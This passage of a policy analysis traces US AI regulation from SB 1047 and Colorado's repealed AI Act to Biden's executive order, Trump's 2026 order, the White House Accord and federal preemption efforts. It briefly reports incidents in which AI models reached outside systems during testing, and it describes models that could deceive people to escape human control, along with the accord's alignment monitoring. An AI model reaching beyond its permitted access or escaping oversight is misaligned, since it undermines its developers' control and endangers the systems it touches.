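The failed bill arguably made the later laws possible, since the veto led to the experts' report, which led to SB 53 and the laws modelled on it. Without SB 1047, there is little reason to think California would have had a frontier AI law by September 2025. It also helped that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, as SB 53's findings note, so requiring the plans by law placed little extra burden on them.

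The less hopeful interpretation is that the fight over SB 1047 made transparency the most that a state could pass, and so delayed binding rules by two years. The history of the drafts gives this some support. Legislators in California and New York took audits out of their bills, and Hochul removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws and other preparatory measures "have felt like all that was possible". The delay for audits is two years, since SB 1047 would have required them from 2026 and Illinois will require them from 2028. None of the three states has a duty of care yet.

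But those two years were lost to the veto, compared with a world in which Newsom signed SB 1047. Showing that the bill itself did harm requires a comparison with a world in which nobody proposed it, and nothing suggests that any state would then have had compulsory audits by 2026. Amodei gives another reason for settling for transparency, that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and this would have been just as true without the fight over the bill.

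New York's experience also fits poorly with the idea that the 2024 veto limited what later laws could do. Its legislature passed a ban on releasing dangerous models less than nine months after Newsom's veto, so the defeat in California had not scared New York legislators away from binding rules. SB 53 did more to limit New York's law, because it gave Hochul a milder text to demand instead. If that counts as harm to later safety efforts, it came from SB 53, a narrow law that had passed, rather than from the failure of the overbroad SB 1047.

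On this evidence, SB 1047 probably helped later laws more than it hurt them, although it may have made Governors Newsom and Hochul more cautious. Their offices' negotiating papers would be the best evidence of whether it did. The bill did lasting damage if aides wanted the audits or the release ban removed because they feared another fight like the one over SB 1047, but not if they were responding to ordinary lobbying by companies that objected to the new texts.

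Comparing states is less conclusive. Neither Illinois nor New York had been through a fight on the scale of the one over SB 1047, yet Illinois passed an audit requirement almost unanimously and New York dropped one. Timing may explain the difference. Illinois acted in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made the cybersecurity risk much harder to dismiss, and the bill's House sponsor alluded to that model when Pritzker signed it. An attempt in California to add audits to SB 53, or to widen its definition of an incident, would be a better test, though still an imperfect one because the state gets a new governor in January 2027.

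## Colorado's AI Act: delay, lawsuit and repeal

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, got further than SB 1047. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, but the legislature postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in 2026, before any company had to obey it. The Act concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not catastrophic risk, so its failure is evidence on whether opposition to one kind of AI rule spreads to a different kind.

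### What the 2024 Act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied mainly to high-risk AI systems, which make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one. These decisions covered education, jobs, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The Act put duties on developers, who build or substantially modify such systems, and on deployers, who use them.

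Both had to take reasonable care to protect Coloradans from algorithmic discrimination, which the Act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as race, sex, age or disability. A company that met the Act's more specific duties could expect a court to presume that it had taken reasonable care. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Such discrimination was already illegal, but the Act added a duty to look for it in advance and document the search.

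Suppose that a haulage company with 200 employees buys software that scores job applications, and that 300 Coloradans apply for ten jobs. A recruiter looks at the scores and then decides whom to hire. The software counts as high-risk because its scores can change the outcome, even though a human makes the decision. Its developer would have had to supply documents on the training data, the known limitations and the tests for bias. The haulage company would then have had to:

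1. write a risk management programme, keep it up to date and make it reasonable by the standards of a recognised framework;
2. assess the software's impact every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification;
3. publish a statement on its website about the high-risk systems it used and how it managed the risk of discrimination;
4. tell all 300 applicants, before deciding, that it was using the software and for what purpose;
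5. send the 290 rejected applicants its main reasons, the software's part in the decision and the type and source of the data, and let them correct errors and appeal;
6. check every year that the software was not discriminating, and report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

None of these tasks seems outrageous for a company that lets software influence who gets work. But the fifth is awkward because the company did not build the software and may not know why an applicant got a low score. If all 290 letters had been defective and the state had treated each as a separate violation, the maximum fine would have been $5.8 million. A cautious lawyer would have mentioned that figure, even though a real fine would almost certainly have been far smaller. The Act also gave a defence to companies that found and fixed their own mistakes while following a recognised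 framework.

A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time staff could usually skip the risk programme, the assessments, the yearly check and the website statement if it did not train the software on its own data and used it as the developer intended. It still owed reasonable care and had to send the notices and rejection letters. Small companies had a real complaint about the Act, but a narrower one than its full list of duties suggests. Local technology firms also worried about their position as developers, who got no exemption for size.

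Public bodies objected because they also use such software, for example to decide who qualifies for a service. Polis expected high costs for state and local governments as well as businesses, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Complete Colorado (2026), a news site owned by a free-market think tank, listed three mayors among the critics.

### From a twin bill to a special session

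The Act grew out of a bipartisan working group of about 30 state lawmakers, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of Colorado's Senate, and James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, wrote identical bills for their states that others could copy. As Colorado's bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, said he would veto Connecticut's. Rodriguez went ahead without Connecticut, and his bill passed 41 to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024).

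The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto, saying legislators had rushed the bill through without studying its effects. Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies, signed it on 17 May 2024 "with reservations" about its "complex compliance regime". The attorney general's office, by contrast, had testified that the bill contained too few guardrails.

Less than a month later, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez, the Act's author, signed an open letter promising to revise it. They wanted to narrow the definition of the systems it covered, reduce the responsibility of small companies that only used other people's software, and replace advance disclosures with investigations after the fact.

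Agreeing on the revisions was much harder. In December 2024, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024) set out the changes that two technology trade groups and the state's chamber of commerce wanted. They wanted tighter definitions, a chance to correct violations, an end to compulsory self-reporting, and limits on the attorney general's power to demand documents. They also wanted to replace the consumer's right of appeal with a right to complain to the attorney general.

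Rodriguez introduced a bill to amend the Act, SB 25-318, the next spring. It would have postponed the Act to 2027, and to 2029 for some small businesses, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *What’s Next After Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025). The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) records that a Senate committee shelved it on 5 May. Polis, Weiser and several Democratic members of Congress then urged legislators at least to delay the Act until January 2027. Representative Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored the Act, blocked that effort with a filibuster, Government Technology reported.

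Polis put the Act back on the agenda when he called a special session in August 2025, mainly to close a state budget gap. More than 100 companies and organisations, including Amazon and major health care companies, hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's new bill, SB 25B-004, according to Axios Denver figures cited in *Colorado's AI Act* (Simon, 2025). The bill began as a thirteen-page replacement for the Act that focused on transparency.

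Legislators thought they had a deal on the Sunday night, but by Monday morning it had collapsed over liability. The bill would have made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination, so a victim could recover damages from either. *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (Route Fifty, 2025) reports that Rodriguez blamed large technology companies for sinking the agreement. His explanation is fair but incomplete. Simon, who favoured the Act, adds that Rodriguez had removed the provisions that protected companies from this liability in some circumstances. The 2024 Act did not include joint liability, so the companies were resisting an addition to the law as well as its existing duties.

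Rodriguez withdrew the liability clause, but too late. He then cut the bill down so that it only delayed the Act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The House passed it 48 to 14 and the Senate 29 to 3. Almost all the votes against it came from Democrats who wanted the Act to start on time.

### The lawsuit and the replacement

A working group that Polis had set up proposed a replacement in March 2026. On 9 April, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the Act before it took effect. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), the main claims were that the Act violated the First Amendment by compelling speech, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied people equal protection of the law.

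The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. This was its first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Its complaint focused on equal protection and alleged that the Act both required and authorised discrimination (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). The allegation that the Act authorised discrimination probably refers to its exception for systems that companies use solely to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

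Colorado Attorney General Weiser and xAI jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement, and it did so on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) quotes the order, which bars the attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also applies to any law that replaced the Act that session.

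After two years of failed negotiations, the replacement became law in two weeks. According to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, the Senate passed it on 7 May and the House on 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Both chambers passed it by very large majorities. Rodriguez sponsored it, as did Titone, who had filibustered against delaying the old Act the year before, so at least some of the old Act's firmest defenders found the new one acceptable.

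### The two laws compared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the term "high-risk" and regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision.

| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems | Any technology that uses personal data and computation to help decide about a person, with listed exceptions |
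| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty; older discrimination laws still apply, and courts divide fault between developer and deployer |
| Risk programme | Required | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial modifications | None |
| Developer's documents | Uses, data, limitations, tests for bias and how to monitor the system | Uses, categories of data, known limitations and instructions for human review |
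| Website statement | Required of developers and deployers | None |
| Notice before a decision | Normally sent directly to each person | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's role, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the system's role, with more detail on request |
| Correcting data | Yes | Yes, on request |
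| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Reporting discrimination to the state | Within 90 days | None |
| Small deployers | Partial exemption below 50 staff | No exemption |
| Correcting violations | A defence for companies that found and fixed the problem themselves | Usually 60 days to fix it after a notice, until 2030 |

The haulage company would no longer have to write a risk programme or study its software for bias, and it could put one notice on its careers page instead of contacting all 300 applicants. It would still have to write to the people it rejected. The company with 40 employees would gain less, because the 2024 Act had already excused it from most of the work that the new Act abolishes. Larger companies benefited most, although much of the public case for revision had been about small ones.

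The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the new law's scope significantly narrower. The duties are certainly narrower, and hospitals and other health care providers are now largely exempt except in employment. It is less clear that the law covers a narrower range of technology, because a tool no longer has to meet the old definition of AI. In October, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce was still asking for confirmation that simple cut-off rules fell outside the law.

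PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the state shifted its attention from the technology to its outcomes. This is half right. Rejected applicants keep most of the rights that the 2024 Act promised, and there is now a deadline for giving them an explanation. But Colorado removed the parts of the Act that might have prevented discrimination, which were its main purpose. An applicant cannot tell from a letter about one decision that the software marks down everyone over fifty.

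### Where the new law stands

SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the lawsuit was continuing in early October 2026 and enforcement was still suspended. If the court's order remains in force and no ruling comes by mid-December, companies will have duties in January that the state cannot yet enforce.

The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by that date. His office published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed several revisions in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, but asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

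The dispute over breadth has continued in these rules. Under the draft, the state would presume that software had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached a matching result. Crenshaw objects that a recruiter may have reached the same conclusion independently. The objection has some merit, but without such a presumption a company could escape the law by having someone approve every score. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology companies and banks also asked for changes. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations asked for stronger rules.

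### Design, lobbying and Washington

The Act's design explains why so few people in power would defend it as written. By June 2024 the governor, the attorney general and the Act's sponsor had all promised to change it, even though Democrats controlled the state government. The Act covered employers, lenders, insurers, hospitals and public bodies, which gave them a shared reason to oppose it, much as the broad laws of the 1970s had united American businesses. A law on hiring software alone would have faced a much smaller coalition.

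Still, the Act never took effect, so nobody ever measured the burden. Its critics relied on forecasts, as SB 1047's critics had. The delay also meant that no job applicant ever got an explanation or won an appeal under the Act, so there were no beneficiaries to object when the legislature took those rights away. After the special session, Simon concluded that the Act had proved remarkably hard to undo, but the legislature replaced it less than nine months later.

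Industry pressure is clearest in the terms of the replacement law. SB 26-189 made four of the five main changes that trade groups requested in December 2024. It rewrote the definitions, gave companies time to correct violations, ended self-reporting and removed the attorney general's routine power to demand assessments. It kept human review in a weaker form. Each party is now liable for its own share of the fault, which is much closer to what developers wanted than the clause that wrecked the 2025 deal. Developers did not get everything they wanted, because the law also forbids contracts that shift liability for a company's own discrimination to the other party. The industry's requests also overlapped with concerns about the original law's design, since the governor's letter of June 2024 had asked for several of the same changes.

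Federal action seems to have mattered least. Rodriguez's August 2025 draft would already have replaced the Act with a transparency law, the working group reported before xAI sued, and pressure to replace the Act was almost two years old when the Justice Department became involved. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, and it probably made a return to the old Act look hopeless, but replacing the Act did not end the suit. The Act would very likely have lost its assessments and risk programmes without federal action.

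### Similar bills elsewhere, and frontier rules

Other states dropped or weakened similar bills, and opponents used Colorado's troubles to argue against them. In June 2024, Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, described Polis's signing statement as a cautionary tale for other states. In May 2025, the president of the Colorado Technology Association told legislators that states which had tried to follow Colorado had shelved their bills or seen governors veto them, according to KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025). Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, had vetoed a comparable bill that March. Texas passed a law, but Simon suggests that lobbying had left it with only provisions that are nearly impossible to prove.

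This looks like spillover harm from Colorado's Act, but the Connecticut case casts doubt on that. MultiState reports that Lamont threatened a veto the day before Colorado's legislature approved its own bill, so Colorado's experience cannot have caused the threat. Governors in several states may have independently disliked this kind of law for the same reasons. The failure of Connecticut's bill also hurt Colorado's Act, because it left Colorado alone, and that isolation became one of the main arguments for delaying the Act.

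Colorado and Connecticut both still passed AI laws after this experience. Mills reports that the first duties under Connecticut's new law began in October 2026, including one that makes employers disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs. Colorado passed a separate law on chatbot safety in the same session in which it repealed the 2024 Act. The Act took up a great deal of legislative time over two years, but it did not produce a consensus against regulation, even in Colorado.

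There is even less sign that the Act harmed frontier safety rules. Newsom signed SB 53 a month after Colorado delayed its Act, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law less than two months after Colorado replaced it. Frontier laws affect only a few developers and impose no duties on ordinary employers, so most of the coalition against Colorado's Act had no reason to oppose them. But the Act gave opponents of state regulation a convenient example, and President Trump named it in his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws.

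The lawsuit could do more damage than the repeal. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI claims First Amendment protection for the work of building a model, which it calls an "expressive act". If courts accept that, or hold that a state may not compel developers to describe the risks of their systems, companies could use the ruling to challenge SB 53 and the laws modeled on it, which depend on mandatory safety plans and reports. A ruling based only on equal protection would not help them, because those laws do not concern discrimination.

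## Biden's AI executive order and the party divide over AI safety

Joe Biden established the main federal safety rule for frontier models by executive order in October 2023. Donald Trump cancelled it at the start of his second term, and his Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. Some people in the AI safety movement now regard Biden's order as a mistake. They think that by putting their policies through one Democratic administration, they made a fairly neutral subject partisan and created lasting Republican opposition. If they are right, the order did a lot of harm to later safety efforts.

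### What the order required

The binding part of the order was short. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to make developers of "dual-use foundation models" report their current and planned training, how they protected the model weights and who held them, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. A model counted as dual-use if it could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or by deceiving people to escape human control.

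Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California later used the 10^26 figure. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' size and location. The smallest cluster covered could have performed 10^26 operations in just under twelve days at its theoretical maximum speed.

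Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The duty did not let the government stop anyone from training or releasing a model. He used separate emergency powers for planned rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

The same document set out eight principles for federal AI policy. In one, the administration promised workers "a seat at the table", including through collective bargaining, and said employers should not use AI to worsen jobs or monitor staff unduly. In another, it committed to "advancing equity and civil rights" and cited an earlier order on racial equity. Others covered privacy, consumers and competition.

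The reporting duty applied to a handful of companies and mostly covered information they already had, so it was not overbroad. But the 36-page order as a whole was very broad, and its opponents could campaign against all of it.

### How the order became a Republican target

The order let developers cross its threshold whenever they liked, provided they sent in their reports, so it did not limit development. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reported that week that the first critics, from the technology industry and universities, nevertheless said it set an arbitrary limit on developing the next generation of models. One of them was Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive and a board partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Critics wanted the government to punish misuse and strengthen defences instead, much as it lets anyone buy a hammer and prosecutes people who hit someone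 with it.

The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, saying it was dangerous, hindered innovation and imposed radical left-wing ideas on AI. The last charge makes far more sense as a complaint about the order's passages on equity than about reports on biological weapons tests, so including those passages probably made the order an easier target.

A narrower order probably would not have survived either. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's directives on other subjects, so it didn't need to provoke a grievance about AI to be revoked.

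The rhetoric grew harsher over the following months. At a summit in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, was more direct. He spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" and a regulatory capture strategy "based on fearmongering", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In June, the Commerce Department renamed its US AI Safety Institute, which tested models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

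Sacks had a reasonable general point, because large companies can afford compliance costs that small ones cannot. It was weaker as an explanation of why the industry's leaders wanted regulation, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed or criticised SB 1047. His suspicion fitted Anthropic better. The company had hired several former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, suggests that these hires may have worsened relations with Trump's advisers. If so, some of the hostility came from Anthropic's hiring, and a better-drafted order would not have prevented it.

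### What the repeal ended and what survived

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) said the Trump administration spent its first year systematically dismantling "every meaningful AI safety effort" that Biden had built. This is true of the compulsory part, since developers no longer had to tell the government about large training runs, the security of their weights or the results of their tests.

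The voluntary part did better. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had renegotiated and kept the institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. In January 2026 a Republican Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, and the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that it was still underfunded compared with similar bodies abroad. Congress approved the money three months before Mythos Preview caused alarm, so at least some Republicans already valued government testing.

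Biden's order had specifically required developers to share the results of any tests of a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, the ability that made Mythos Preview famous. With the repeal, officials lost their legal right to such results and had to rely on each company's cooperation. The order had anticipated this risk quite well, despite Amodei's view that rules written so early were likely to miss the main risks.

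### Whether the order turned Republicans against safety rules

Local Republican officials moved towards majority support for AI regulation between 2022 and 2023, although Democrats were more supportive. State legislators of both parties backed early AI bills before either party had an established position. By 2025 Republicans had an established position against regulation. Trump officials later pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills that would have imposed safety and transparency requirements on AI companies, Platformer reported.

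But the officials applied this pressure because Republicans in two conservative states were considering such laws. Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also co-wrote a 2023 plan to license developers of powerful models and a 2025 bill to require federal evaluation of such models before release, both much stricter than Biden's order. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. In July 2025, all but one of the Republicans who voted supported stripping a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against.

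An advocate who had lobbied Republican congressional staff wrote in 2025 that they were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the administration's official position. This suggests that the staff were influenced more by their party's leader than by resentment of Biden's order. Opposition caused by resentment should have appeared soon after the order was issued in October 2023 and lasted even if Trump changed his views, while opposition caused by deference to Trump should have begun when he took a position and changed when he did.

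The timing of changes in survey responses favours deference as the explanation. *Support for AI Development*, a repeated survey of Americans, found that average Republican support for developing AI exceeded Democratic support from December 2024, more than a year after the order and a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The difference between the parties' trends was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but that does not show how large it was. *Support for AI Development* suggests that people may be more favourable to powerful technology when their own party controls the government. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar pattern in the Axios Harris poll, in which the parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024 and very differently by 2026.

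These surveys measured opinions of AI and its developers, not of safety rules. A person can admire OpenAI and still want the government to test its models. In another survey, majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little about AI, ScienceBlog reported.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes closer to testing party cues, the signals people take from a party about what to think. In its preregistered experiment, participants read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates and answered questions about regulation. In one sample, 1,477 people rated the Republican Party 5.4 out of 7 on average and the Democrats 2.45. They averaged 3.14 on a scale from 1, a strong focus on safety, to 7, a strong focus on innovation. About 41 per cent agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately. Reading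 about deception may have made some of them warier, but their answers do not suggest that Biden had turned them against AI safety.

The experiment varied which party misused AI, not which party proposed a rule. A direct test would describe the same reporting requirement to one group as Biden's and to another as Trump's, then compare the two groups' support. In 2026 the administration created a rough version of this test by adopting policies similar to Biden's under Trump's name.

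### The administration changes course

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave roughly 50 companies access so that they could repair their systems. Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, GZERO Media reported. On 17 April the administration met Amodei, although the Pentagon had recently blacklisted his company, Anthropic, for refusing to give the military unrestricted use of its models.

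By early May the White House was considering a formal government review of new models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said developers should release them only after they had been "proven safe", and compared this to drug approval. CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The industry then regained some of what it had lost. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). A leaked draft would have given the government 90 days of early access to the most capable models. The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, reduced this to 30 days. It left participation voluntary and ruled out its use to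 create a compulsory licence.

In a far more coercive step ten days later, the Commerce Department barred everyone who was not a US national from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban applied even to foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended access for all users in response. The department lifted the ban less than three weeks later, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. By then Anthropic had agreed to add safeguards against the misuse of Fable 5 for cyberattacks. At about the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few organisations that the White House had approved, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*.

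Biden's order gave officials less control over who could use a model, and it published its threshold and listed what companies had to report. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration kept its new review framework private and that developers of open-weight models could not tell whether they could submit their models. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

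On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of protection:

1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and use;
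2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It originally had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the January date, and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

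| Subject | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for biological data, until officials set other criteria | Those the National Security Agency designates after classified tests | Frontier models of the companies that signed |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and misaligned models |
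| What developers do | Report training, security and test results | May give the government up to 30 days' access before other partners | Set up controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |

### What changed minds

Mythos Preview best explains the timing and the June order's focus on cyberattacks. Officials met with banks within days of its announcement, and the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) listed an article about the model among the sources for its summary of the order. A break-in to a bank's systems is also a concrete threat, which Bessent could explain to banks much more easily than the loss of human control over AI. After OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model's abilities, the danger became harder to dismiss as Anthropic's fearmongering.

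Other changes made officials more receptive. Sacks had left his post in late March, before the announcement, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Bessent took over much of his role. Tech Brew describes them as more security-minded. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles was receptive to Bessent's worries about the financial sector and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Public anger about data centres was also putting the administration at odds with some of its own voters before the midterm elections.

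The September accord was also prompted by incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed over the summer, in which their models had reached outside systems during testing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the accord as Washington's response to these and other safety failures, which would explain why it asks companies to make sure their models do not hack other systems.

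By the time Republicans in the White House changed their position, the design of Biden's order no longer mattered. They changed it because of new evidence and new advisers, not because anyone had drafted a better version of the order.

Two specialists at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, doubt that the administration's position changed much. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that the June order is voluntary and that most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. They are right about the order, but they wrote before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The administration had become willing to intervene forcefully but still would not write a binding rule that applied to everyone.

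### How long the backlash lasted

How long the opposition lasted depends on what was being opposed. Open contempt for safety testing lasted about fifteen months, from January 2025 to the spring of 2026, and the testing itself continued throughout. That is short compared with the decade that Patashnik thinks federal climate policy lost after the cap-and-trade bill, but it was long enough that the government had no right to developers' test results when Mythos Preview appeared.

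Opposition to binding federal duties has lasted longer, and in December 2026 the administration still preferred voluntary commitments. Biden's order explains at most part of this. The administration is sceptical of regulation in general, and it persuaded every G20 country to endorse principles that discourage new AI regulators. A Republican president might have preferred voluntary commitments even without the order.

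Hostility to people has faded more slowly than hostility to policies. In April 2026, while officials were returning to model testing, the administration dismissed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment to lead CAISI. Unnamed officials told reporters they had not been told about the appointment. In September, Basu still called Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman" in an article about the accord Amodei had just signed at the White House.

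## Attempts in Washington to override state AI laws

The White House kept campaigning against state AI laws after it returned to safety testing in 2026. Between May 2025 and June 2026, Republicans in Washington tried four times to override those laws, the last time with Democratic partners, but they had not passed a statute by December 2026. A statute would have been the most damaging form of backlash. Colorado's repeal of its AI Act removed protections only for people in Colorado, while an act of Congress passed in reaction to Colorado's Act could also have voided the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which have nothing to do with discrimination in hiring.

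Preemption also blocks laws that no state has written yet. The harm to later safety efforts could be very large, because a ban on state laws leaves only the safety rules Congress passes in their place, if any, and only Congress can lift the ban. At a September 2025 hearing, transcribed in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026), Georgia Democrat Hank Johnson said that people harmed by an AI product could also lose the right to sue for negligence unless Congress expressly preserved it. The Supreme Court has held that when Congress overrides a state's "requirements", these include duties that come from court decisions.

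### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. It included no federal safety rule. The House added an exception for criminal penalties and passed the bill 215 to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that a moratorium would have blocked, from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving vehicles, as Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported.

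Supporters of overriding state laws mostly cited the number of bills. The Washington Times (2025) reported that House Republicans were reacting to more than 1,000 AI bills in a year and to the spread of European-style rules. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, made a fuller case two weeks before the House vote, pointing to SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's Act. They called SB 1047 a threat to innovation outside California, although Newsom had vetoed it seven months earlier. They also acknowledged that some of the 1,000 bills only proposed to study AI or help state governments use it, so the figure overstates the burden.

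The best evidence that Colorado's Act helped the moratorium is that the moratorium's backers cited Governor Polis. When he signed the Act, Polis asked for a federal approach that would preempt state burdens. A year later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who worked on AI policy in the House, told a committee that Polis supported the moratorium, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Polis reportedly wanted a shorter one. Citing him was useful because he was a Democratic governor who regretted his own state's law, though he had doubted the law from the start.

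Obernolte blamed states for the failure of a federal privacy law, because they felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and would not give them up. He wanted a moratorium before states became just as attached to their AI laws. That concern applied to well-designed laws as much as to badly designed ones.

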